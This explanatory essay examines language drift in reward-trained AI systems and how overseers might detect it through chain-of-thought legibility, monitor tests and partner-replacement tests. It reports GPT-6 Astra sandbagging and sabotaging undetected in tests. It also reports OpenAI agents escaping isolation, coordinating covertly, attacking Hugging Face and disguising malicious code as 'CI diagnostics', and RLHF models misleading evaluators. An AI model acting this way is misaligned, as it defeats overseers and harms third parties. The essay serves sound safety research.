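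Sullivan and Koller say they don't know how steeply reward rises with drift in practice, and they have not yet tested the third theorem experimentally. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, extra rewards made reasoning easier to verify without lowering accuracy, so on some tasks the reward lost by limiting drift can be too small to notice.

The first theorem is better supported because its claim is only that reward for correct answers permits drift. It doesn't establish how often real training produces drift. A run in the theorem is any sequence of models with non-decreasing reward, including those that no gradient method would follow.

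### The arithmetic experiment

To find out when drift happens, Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models (Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B) on GSM8K, a collection of school-level arithmetic word problems. Base models have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained to follow instructions. They trained each model with RLVR and, separately, with supervised training on worked solutions, using five random seeds for each combination, for 30 runs in total.

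The researchers measured *legibility*, or how well an outside reader can tell where the reasoning is going, rather than distance from human language. They cut off each chain of thought at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three other small models, all trained to follow instructions, read each fragment without seeing the question and guessed the answer. A guess counted as correct if it matched the answer given by the model that wrote the chain of thought, even if that answer was wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a chain of thought shows that Sarah spends $12 on notebooks and $4 on pens, so a reader can guess 16 before the total appears.

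The table gives each base model's accuracy, its accuracy after training, and the difference in legibility between RLVR and supervised training. The legibility difference is an area between two curves, not a percentage. A negative number means the RLVR model's reasoning was harder to follow. "Sibling runs" are models of the same type trained the same way with different seeds.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
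|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, first answer right | 6% | 2% | 41% |
| Base model, last answer right | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised training | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Outside readers, best models | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Outside readers, models matched for accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Sibling runs, best models | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| Sibling runs, models matched for accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

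RLVR made reasoning harder to follow than supervised training did in Llama and Gemma, but not in Qwen. Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference to how new the task was to each model. After answering, the base models went on to invent more questions and answer those too. The program checked only the last answer, so a correct first answer could earn nothing. Qwen gave the right answer first or last 61% of the time, and about two-thirds of its improvement under RLVR came from learning to stop. It could earn most of the reward by making an existing habit more frequent, which the researchers call *behavior sharpening*.

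Llama and Gemma could solve few of the problems before training. Llama's accuracy rose to about three times its starting level, and Gemma's to about four times. To improve, they had to find methods they had seldom or never used, and the reward did nothing to keep those methods readable. This explanation fits other work that Sullivan and Koller cite, in which reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model when such solutions exist. Gemma changed less than Llama, perhaps because it was right so rarely that it received little reward to learn from.

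This account is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it. Qwen was the largest of the three and by far the best at arithmetic, so task novelty isn't the only difference between it and the others. A stronger test would be to train the same model on familiar tasks and on new ones.

The legibility score can also fall for reasons other than strange language. In one problem, Siobhan has 2 fewer jewels than Aaron, who has 25. After RLVR, Llama wrote "2 - 25 = 23". The answer is right, but a reader who saw only "2 - 25 =" might well guess −23, and the score would count this as illegible. The gap remained between models of equal accuracy, which makes general weakness a less likely explanation, but such models can still make different kinds of mistakes.

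The comparison may also favor supervised training. The supervised models learned to imitate GSM8K's own worked solutions, and the reader models had probably been trained on many solutions in that style. An unfamiliar layout may be harder for a reader model to predict even if a person would find it just as clear. The test involved no human readers, so it can't show how much harder the reasoning became for people.

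### What changed in the small models' language

The sample solutions contain mild structural drift. After RLVR, Gemma wrote "Chicken sausages are 38" twice in a row, and Llama wrote "The shoes cost for each pair of shoes is 60". Both are clumsy but easy to understand.

Sullivan and Koller also report a change of meaning. One problem is to work out what a new customer pays a dog groomer who charges $100 and offers 30% off. Llama's solution labels the $100 "the total cost of the dog", subtracts the discount, and only at the end gives $70 as the cost of the grooming. In another solution, the figure labelled as the total number of sheep in three cities covers only two of them, and the model adds the third city's sheep afterwards.

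These could be semantic drift, with "total" coming to mean a running total, or they could be a weak model's errors that happened not to affect the answer. To tell which, we would have to count how often the model uses a phrase in the new sense, as with "teaching" for "man" in the translation game. Sullivan and Koller present the examples as anecdotes.

To check that the models were using what they wrote, the researchers replaced a chain of thought with one of similar length from another question. The model became much less likely to give its original answer, so the words carried information that affected the answer.

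Sibling runs of Llama and Gemma were worse at interpreting one another's reasoning after RLVR than after supervised training. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction, like the separately trained pairs in the landmark game that settled on different codes. But the same result could also occur if the reasoning became harder for every reader to follow. Showing that each run has its own dialect would require comparing how well a model interprets its own reasoning with how well its siblings interpret it.

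The Qwen result suggests how sharpening might affect this. Models from different RLVR runs read one another's output much better than models from different supervised runs did, even at equal accuracy, although outside readers found both kinds of output about equally legible. Perhaps the RLVR runs had all strengthened the same tendencies of the base model.

Sullivan and Koller also list as limits that they used one dataset and only small models, and that the drift they saw was less severe than in some large models. The readers' own language could have shifted during their training, so the researchers averaged over three readers.

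### Mixed languages in larger models

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned to reason by reinforcement learning without first imitating worked examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, especially English and Chinese. For the next version, DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning for the model to imitate before reinforcement learning, and added a reward for keeping to one language. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes the DeepSeek team's finding that the language reward caused "a slight degradation" in performance.

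As Sullivan and Koller say, this finding is consistent with their third theorem. But the theorem doesn't predict how large the negative effect should be, so almost any negative effect would be consistent with it, including one too small to measure.

Later studies link language mixing more directly to reinforcement learning. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) followed models through their development and identified reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the key trigger for switching between English and Chinese. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models mix languages mainly in their reasoning and tend to answer in the language of the question, as one would expect from a reward that checks only the answer. Both studies found more mixing on harder problems.

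The mixing may also help. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, models solved more problems from MATH500, a set of competition mathematics questions, when they could use both languages than when the researchers restricted them to one. The restriction itself could have caused some of this difference by forcing the models away from their most likely next word. A follow-up provides better evidence. A small added classifier predicted whether each possible switch would help, and using these predictions to guide the switches gave better results than keeping to one language, so at least some switches seem to be useful.

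Mixing languages may not be drift at all. Sullivan and Koller point out that bilingual people do it too, and leave open whether it counts under their definition. If each phrase keeps its grammar and ordinary meaning, a person who reads both languages can follow the whole chain. For someone who reads only one, the effect is closest to structural drift, and a translation would repair it, though it would not repair the use of "punk" for "child".

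### Reasoning that people cannot read

More serious cases come from the most capable models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found illegible reasoning when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5. Sullivan and Koller reproduce an excerpt in which fragments such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", broken up by stray quotation marks, appear between ordinary phrases such as "Now final code steps". This is structural drift because the grammar has broken down. "Illusions" may also have acquired a private meaning, but the excerpt is too short to establish that.

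Jose (2025) found that leading reasoning models sometimes write seemingly nonsensical passages within otherwise valid reasoning. When Jose removed these passages, performance fell considerably. Sullivan and Koller, who also describe this work, infer that the text was legible to the model. If so, the passages could be a code that the model uses in its reasoning, which would make them semantic as well as structural drift.

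The passage might instead help by giving the model more computation. A language model does another round of computation for each word it writes before answering, whatever the word is, so removing a passage removes both its content and that computation. Replacing the passage with different nonsense of the same length would separate the two effects. If the model did just as well, the original words would have carried no message, and there would be no changed meaning for a person to learn.

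Sullivan and Koller also cite an example from text written for users. People who work with Anthropic's Claude models have nicknamed the models' style "Claudish" and built tools that translate it into plain English. One translation changes "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" to "Only owners can merge". The original is grammatical, and programmers use "land" for merging code, so its words keep their usual meaning within the trade. It is closer to unexplained jargon than to structural, semantic or functional drift. The example also doesn't show that reinforcement learning produced the style. Showing that would require samples from before and after that stage of training.

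### What GPT-6 Astra leaves out

A chain of thought can also become less useful while its language stays clear. When GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that someone reading its chain of thought is less able to detect misbehavior. The decrease is described as "substantial" in the fuller technical document, as quoted by The Stack, a technology news site.

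OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. In tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text.

These findings don't involve broken grammar or words with new meanings. If a chain of thought leaves out what the model is about to do, and a reader takes it as a full account, the failure is functional in the wider sense. But the findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring. They show what it can do with its language when told to, whereas drift would be a change in what it does by default. The finding that Astra's chains of thought contain less incriminating information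 comes closer to drift, if it also holds without such instructions. Even then, some of the decrease could reflect better behavior, since OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. A fair comparison would therefore use chains of thought that accompany the same misbehavior.

Astra's design may also have contributed to the decrease. Fortune (2026) reports that the model uses recurrent depth, which passes information through some of the same layers repeatedly, and that part of its reasoning therefore never appears in natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues objected that the original press report had caused undue alarm, and said that OpenAI had limited its use of the technique. To the extent that recurrent depth explains the decrease, the decrease isn't language drift. The remaining words could keep their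 grammar and meaning while more of the reasoning happens outside the text, and a training reward for clearer writing would not restore the missing steps.

### Messages between OpenAI's agents

Evidence from agents that write to one another is closer to the older experiments. The largest collection of such messages comes from a security incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a hacking test in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret piece of data called a flag. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the messages and about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents'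 behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

The agents wrote messages as the names of folders in a shared store of software packages. The first message on the main board was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent was asking for ideas about a flaw whose output no other part of the program uses ("NO_CONSUMER"). "PHASEONE" comes from the name of the target program, and the "zz" made the message easier to find in the list of folders.

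The words mostly have ordinary or technical meanings once the context is known, but Wijk and colleagues found the messages difficult to interpret without it. They first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a large project, and learned only on their third visit that the agents were using it as another agent's name. They never worked out what one agent meant by an instruction to "bind" a "forge". The agents often seemed to immediately understand messages that contained too little information for an outsider to follow.

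This resembles the picture game, where the joint listener understood what people could not. But Wijk and colleagues suggest the simpler explanation that the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. They shared context, like two colleagues when one says "it's broken again" and the other knows which machine to check. To demonstrate pragmatic drift, researchers would have to give people and agents the same background and find that people still drew different conclusions.

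Some words did gain special meanings. An agent called itself "poisoned" if it had already seen a flag obtained by an unapproved route, because it expected the scoring program to find this in its records and disqualify it. A person is unlikely to guess that meaning but can learn it in one sentence. The usage spread during a single set of evaluation runs, presumably while the models' weights stayed fixed. It is a context-dependent convention by the earlier test of restarting with an empty conversation, and it would disappear once the agents lost access to the board.

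The cause of the missing articles and verbs is less clear. Folder names and a limit on message length both favor clipped wording. The agents' private chains of thought did not have to fit into folder names, yet they were also clipped, with lines such as "Need decide" and "Team asks test". Training is a more likely cause there, although the excerpts are short, and a reward for brevity would have the same effect as a reward that ignored wording. Even with the full transcripts, Wijk and colleagues marked passages of reasoning whose meaning they were unsure of.

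The incident doesn't show how the agents learned to write this way, because the investigators had agreed not to examine how training produced the behavior. According to an OpenAI presentation they cite, agents had been using unapproved message boards during training since May. If those exchanges helped agents earn reward, training would have reinforced the messages that worked between copies of one model, much as it did for the speaker and its joint listener. Comparing samples of the agents' messages from before and after May could test this.

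In at least one case, an agent submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under the title "Draft: CI diagnostics", which suggests routine automated checks. The title was in clear English but would have misled anyone who relied on it. This would be functional drift if training had made such descriptions more common. It is not semantic or pragmatic drift, because the words kept their usual meaning and any programmer would have read them the same way. Wijk and colleagues report only that clear attempts to deceive people were rare in what they found, and they relied on another AI model for much of the search.

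### Answers that convince people without being right

The best evidence that training can make a model's language misleading to people comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a different kind of reward. People judge the model's answers, and the model learns to produce answers they approve of. But people can approve of a wrong answer if it looks right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied this with questions and programming problems, and concluded that an imperfect reward taught models to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong.

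The reward can rise without any gain in accuracy. Suppose a model is right half the time, and people approve of 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. They approve of 55% of its answers overall, and 73% of the approved answers are right. Training then makes the model explain its answers more confidently, which raises approval of wrong answers to 60% and changes nothing else. Overall approval rises to 70%, but only 57% of the approved answers are now right. A convincing explanation has become weaker evidence that the answer is right, just as an agent's request for books is weaker evidence that it values them when it also requests worthless ones.

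Here, fluent language with its ordinary meaning leads people to a false conclusion, which is the outcome that defines functional drift. But this isn't language drift in the strict sense, because the reward depends on how the answer reads. Sullivan and Koller also leave out cases in which a model exploits a faulty judge of its text.

The same study also tried rewarding correctness alone, which is task reward in the same sense as in the older experiments. The model earned reward only if its answer to a question was correct or its program passed every test. Its explanations for the questions were generally unconvincing, and people tended to say they were unsure. People became more confident about the programs, and their confidence matched the results better.

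Here, people who read the model's explanations were less likely to be persuaded of something false under task reward than under the imperfect reward, because a wrong answer earned nothing however persuasive its explanation was. But task reward did not reward good explanations either, and readers often could not tell whether an answer was right.

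## What an overseer can detect, and rival views on which drift is worst

A person or model that oversees an agent by reading what it writes can have the same trouble as the people who read those explanations. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated monitor that reads a model's chain of thought and flags anything suspicious, so that developers can block the response, replace it with a safer action or examine it more closely. A developer could monitor messages between agents in the same way.

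The overseer has to judge what a message means and what the agents will do next. In the picture game, someone who can see both pictures can check a description against them, while someone with only the transcript has to take the words at their ordinary meaning. Overseers of working agents are often closer to the transcript reader's position, because people delegate a task partly to avoid checking every detail. A developer can also rerun the agents with a different partner or different wording.

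### Scoring the text alone

The easiest test is to calculate how probable a message is under a language model that was not used in the agents' training. This test needs only the text and detects structural drift. It misses a swapped noun in a fluent sentence, and it wrongly flags technical jargon, unusual names and text in two languages.

An average over a long text can also hide a short garbled passage. Suppose ordinary words have a penalty of 3 nats each, and a 1,000-word chain of thought contains 20 words of gibberish at 12 nats each. The average rises only from 3 to 3.18. If the overseer scores each 20-word stretch separately, the gibberish stands out with an average of 12.

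Korbak and colleagues also suggest asking another language model to assess how clear and coherent a chain of thought is. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) provides a prompt that lets any capable model score *legibility*, which is whether a person could follow the reasoning, and *coverage*, which is whether the text includes all the reasoning needed to reach the output. A coverage score can reveal missing steps, which a probability score cannot.

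Sullivan and Koller cite work by Zhu and colleagues (2026), who used prompts to compress text into a form that people cannot read but language models still understand about as well as the original. A monitor that can read such text is useful, but a high legibility score from it is weak evidence that a person could read the text.

### Checking messages against known facts

An overseer can detect semantic drift by comparing a message with the picture or source text it is based on. One false statement could be an ordinary mistake, so the overseer has to find the same substitution repeatedly, such as "punk" for "child". This takes many checks when the word is rare. If a swapped word appears in one message in 100, a random sample of 100 messages has a 63% chance of including it at least once, and raising that chance to 95% takes 299 messages.

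The overseer also has to know the facts that the message describes, but often relies on the message because it cannot check them. Similarly, readers who struggle to understand an original text may be less able to tell whether a translation has kept its meaning (*When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, 2026). An overseer can check cases where the facts are known and assume that the agent uses words the same way elsewhere. This assumption is weakest for words that seldom appear in the checked cases.

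### Replacing the partner

If success falls when a person or an independently trained model replaces one agent in a trained pair, the pair may have been using a private code. This test requires a task with a measurable outcome and the ability to rerun the agents. Any of the three kinds of drift can lower success, so the overseer needs the other tests to tell which one is responsible.

Success can also fall because the replacement is less skilled, or because a person refuses a deal that the trained partner would have accepted. In a picture game, also testing both listeners on human-written messages helps to separate skill from a private code. Suppose the trained partner is right 96% of the time with the agent's messages and 86% with human ones, while people are right 88% of the time with the agent's messages and 87% with human ones. The partner is 10 points more accurate with the agent's messages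 than with human ones, while people are only 1 point more accurate. Better vision alone would not easily explain this difference, since it should help with both sets of messages.

The blog post *There might be a canary for chain of thought illegibility* proposes a similar test for reasoning models, in which two models each answer using the other's chain of thought. If the text contains only ordinary language, the better chain of thought should help both models. If each model does best with its own, the text may contain information that only its writer can use. A model might also do better with its own text because it is used to the style, so the result would be a warning rather than proof.

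A replacement model that shares components or training data with the agent may understand messages that people can't, which would hide the drift. But Sullivan and Koller warn that even a model trained on the same data may fail to understand the agent's reasoning.

Replacing the agent's partner with a person doesn't help an overseer detect a message that misleads both equally, such as a request for books that the agent doesn't want.

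### Rewording the message

An overseer can also keep the partner and change the wording. In the picture game, this could mean sending "Her coat is red" instead of "The woman is wearing a red coat". If the partner had always picked the ducks and now guesses, the original sentence probably had an extra meaning for it. If it still picks the ducks, a code is possible, because the signal might be any mention of the coat. Any unfamiliar wording may also make the partner guess, so the overseer should reword some human messages for comparison.

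Korbak and colleagues describe a related test in which researchers alter a chain of thought and see whether the final answer changes. If it seldom does, the text may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. When Sullivan and Koller swapped chains of thought, the probability of the original answer fell by an average of 0.84 to 0.92 in four Qwen runs trained with RLVR, and by 0.34 to 0.46 in four Gemma runs. These drops don't show that a person could read the text.

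### Comparing words with actions

An overseer can detect some functional drift that the other tests miss by comparing an agent's messages with its actions. For example, an agent may write "Deal" and then make a different trade. The overseer needs a record of the agent's actions, and the agent's statements must be specific enough to be proved wrong. The trade may already have gone through before the overseer can compare the two.

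Comparing an agent's past messages with its actions still helps an overseer judge its later messages. Korbak and colleagues report that models often state an intention to misbehave in their chain of thought, with phrases such as "Let's sabotage", and that reading this reasoning can catch misbehavior more effectively than watching actions alone. This early warning is only as reliable as the link between the model's words and its actions, which the comparison tests.

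An overseer who knows which alternatives the partner was choosing between can also detect pragmatic drift from the partner's actions. When a sentence fits both pictures, a partner relying on its ordinary meaning should pick the right one about half the time, and the chance of ten right picks in a row is 1 in 1,024. The partner may instead have learned general patterns in how people write captions, so the overseer should check whether it does as well with ambiguous human captions.

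### Three messages under every test

The table again uses the picture of the woman feeding ducks. The other picture shows her in the same red coat beside a bench, with no ducks. The trained partner picks the picture with the ducks after each original message.

| Test | "woman duck duck feed feed" | "The woman is standing next to a bench." | "The woman is wearing a red coat." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under an independent language model | Flagged | Passes | Passes |
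| Comparison with the target picture | Passes if the checker can make out the words | Flagged: there is no bench | Passes |
| A person replaces the partner | Probably picks the ducks | Picks the bench | Guesses |
| An independent model replaces the partner | Probably picks the ducks | Picks the bench | Guesses, unless it shares the partner's habits |
| The partner gets a paraphrase | Probably still picks the ducks | May go wrong if "seat" replaces "bench" | Guesses if the code depends on the exact sentence |
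| Comparison with the partner's pick | Consistent | Flagged: the partner picks the picture without a bench | Consistent in one round, suspicious over many |

Only the probability score detects the ungrammatical message, though more heavily damaged text would fail other tests too. A single round with a new partner can reveal the problem with the bench sentence but not the one with the coat sentence, because a person who guesses will pick the ducks half the time.

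### A score for conversations between agents

Researchers have also begun to measure the language of interacting models on a larger scale. Pandey, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, introduce a score from 0 to 1 for how varied a set of dialogues is. In simplified notation,

$$\mathrm{CORE}=\frac{H}{\log K_{\max}}\,(1-\rho)^{\alpha}\,(1-\bar{s})^{\beta}$$

The researchers group the dialogues into types of conversation. The entropy $H$ is higher when the dialogues are spread more evenly over these types, and $K_{\max}$ is the maximum number of types. $\rho$ is the share of short word sequences that occur more than once, and $\bar{s}$ is the average similarity between one message and the next. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from the dialogues' own word frequencies and vocabulary growth.

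Pandey and colleagues tested eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in 64 pairings. Each pair held 30 ten-turn dialogues under each of three prompts, for a total of 5,760. The average score was 0.25 for casual conversation, 0.16 for solving a puzzle together, and 0.15 for a negotiation in which the models were told to outwit each other. The last two averages differ by less than 0.01, while the standard deviation within each condition is about 0.16. The models were not trained on task reward during the study, so the differences show the effect of the prompts rather than language drift.

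To look for drift, a developer could calculate CORE before and after fine-tuning. A lower score might reveal agents that keep repeating "to me", or a negotiator that uses only five sentences. But the score doesn't depend on the facts of the task or on whether a person understands the messages. If two agents consistently swapped "heron" and "egret", the repetition term would not change.

A low score also does not mean that a conversation is hard to understand. A dialogue with exchanges such as "How was your week?" scored 0.002, while one about making a spicy tuna roll scored 0.447. The exponents also complicate comparisons, since $\alpha$ ranged from 1.43 to 2.41 across pairs. If half the word sequences are repeats, the repetition term is 0.37 at the lowest $\alpha$ and 0.19 at the highest. Comparing the same agents before and after training would therefore require fixed exponents.

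### Functional drift: nothing in the text looks wrong

Lazaridou and colleagues call pragmatic drift the most severe kind. They note that self-play also produces private habits on tasks that don't involve language. Checks of grammar and literal meaning can't reveal pragmatic drift when the messages are fluent and true, as in their test with human captions.

The case is even stronger for functional drift in the wider sense. Overseers read messages largely to predict what an agent will do, and an agent that agrees to one thing and does another defeats that purpose even if its words keep their meaning. Reward can also directly encourage misleading language, as when an agent gets a better deal by feigning interest.

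A readable chain of thought may also mislead an overseer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that such text gives an impression of transparency but can mislead, and that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Korbak and colleagues warn of a "false sense of safety" when a model can do harmful reasoning internally while its text looks harmless. Clear writing is therefore weak evidence of safety, although leaving reasoning out of the text isn't necessarily drift.

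One reply is that changing the partner or checking the agent's actions can expose functional drift. These tests work well for a private code or a broken deal, if someone runs them and the action can be undone. They work less well for a bluff, because an overseer can recognize one only by knowing what the agent valued.

Another reply is that ambiguity does less harm when people can see it. A person looking at both pictures knows that the red coat doesn't show which one is meant, and could ask a question or refuse to guess. An overseer with only the transcript would see a reasonable description and no sign of a problem.

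### Structural drift: the monitor has nothing to read

Korbak and colleagues argue that Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all leading models, must use the chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently hard tasks. The most dangerous actions, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, probably require such extended reasoning, so a monitor that can read the text has a chance to catch them. Models usually write readable text because they learned from human text, and earlier training also relied on human examples and judgments. But as developers scale up reward for correct answers, training may no longer encourage readable writing.

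If the text becomes unreadable, a monitor can no longer follow any reasoning it still contains. Sullivan and Koller write that illegible chains of thought make it harder to determine a model's intent and predict its actions. They expect this problem to arise where developers are trying to extend the capabilities of the best models. Widespread structural drift can make a whole chain of thought useless to a monitor, whereas one swapped noun affects only the statements that use it.

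Neither paper ranks the three kinds of drift, and the illegible text they describe can include words with new meanings as well as broken grammar. So the papers offer stronger support for the view that unreadable reasoning is a serious practical problem than for the view that loss of grammar is the worst kind of drift.

The main reply is that structural drift is easy to notice, so developers can stop and repair the model. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers might return to a version saved earlier in training if monitorability falls. *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends setting standards for measuring monitorability and making it a key factor in development and deployment decisions. But detecting drift helps only if developers act on it, and returning to an earlier version may lose some of the model's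 ability.

If the chain of thought for an individual answer is unreadable, an overseer could discard it and ask the model to try again. But drift is stored in the weights, so a question that produces unreadable reasoning once will probably do so again. If 30% of the model's attempts were unreadable, three independent attempts would all be unreadable only 2.7% of the time, but three attempts at the same question would probably all be unreadable more often than that.

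*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) raises the possibility of training another model to translate such reasoning into text that people can monitor. This could make the problem harder to see, because a translator that mistranslates a passage may still produce a clear sentence. The overseer would then have a fluent message with the wrong meaning instead of an obviously unreadable one.

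### Semantic drift: a reader is confidently wrong

Writers more often imply than state that semantic drift is the worst kind. The best support for this view comes from research on machine translation, which distinguishes fluency from adequacy (how well a translation keeps the original meaning). In their pilot study *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) found that fluency errors affected users' trust more than adequacy errors did. They acknowledge that misleading translations are rare, but argue that developers should pay particular attention to them because people trust fluent text.

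A message with a swapped word reads fluently but has the wrong meaning. In the picture game, it also causes more errors per message than the other two examples, because people who trust the bench sentence pick the wrong picture every time.

Korbak and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which a model uses words with completely different meanings that people cannot decode. They say this would defeat most attempts at monitoring, although they think learning from human text currently keeps models close to ordinary usage. Commenters on the LessWrong post *The unintelligibility is ours* disagree about whether to expect semantic drift by default in chains of thought. One commenter agrees that the odd language is real but objects that the published examples are cherry-picked.

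The usual reply is that people can learn a shifted vocabulary, as they learn the jargon of a new job. A commenter on *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* suggests prompting a model to translate the private dialect in another copy's chain of thought, or fine-tuning a model to explain how such text affects the answer. The commenter is unsure how to train a model to give explanations people can follow.

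People ask what an unfamiliar technical term means, but a familiar word with a new meaning does not prompt the question. The overseer first has to notice that something is wrong, then find enough cases where the facts are known to work out the new meaning. Further training could change that meaning again, and a glossary for one model might not work for another. Korbak and colleagues suggest that monitors could question the agent, but a drifted agent might answer in the same altered vocabulary.

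### What the ranking depends on

These arguments partly disagree about three quantities: how often each kind of drift occurs, how likely an overseer is to notice it, and how much harm it does if nobody notices. Noticing also has a cost, because someone has to stop the agent, investigate or do the work another way. The expected harm is

$$E=f\,\big[(1-d)\,h+d\,c\big]$$

where $f$ is the number of affected messages, $d$ is the chance of noticing one, $h$ is the harm from a message that nobody notices, and $c$ is the cost of dealing with one that somebody does. The numbers below are invented. They set $h$ to 1 and $c$ to 0.05.

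| Kind of drift | Affected messages per 1,000 | Chance of noticing | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 100 | 99% | 5.95 |
| Semantic | 10 | 30% | 7.15 |
| Functional | 5 | 10% | 4.53 |

Here semantic drift does the most harm, though it is a tenth as common as structural drift. This order is easy to change. If checks against known facts raised the chance of noticing semantic drift to 60%, its expected harm would fall to 4.3, the lowest of the three. If the harm from dealing with an unreadable message were 0.1 instead of 0.05, structural drift would rise to 10.9 and come first. If each unnoticed case of functional drift did twice as much harm, with the table's other values unchanged, functional drift would come first at about 9.

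There is little evidence for choosing real values. Reports of unreadable reasoning show that structural drift occurs in some advanced models, but not how often across models and tasks. Examples of semantic drift in current models are mostly anecdotes, and Lewis and colleagues did not count how often their negotiators feigned interest. People may also report broken grammar more often than other kinds of drift because it is easier to see.

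The calculation also treats every message separately, although one discovery can protect against later harm. Once an overseer knows that an agent uses "bench" for ducks, they can doubt every later message with that word. A broken agreement may give the overseer less guidance about which future promises to doubt, especially if the agent keeps most of them. The harm also depends on the task. A person who picks the wrong picture can try again in the next round, but an agent that deletes a database after promising only to read it may cause an irreversible loss.
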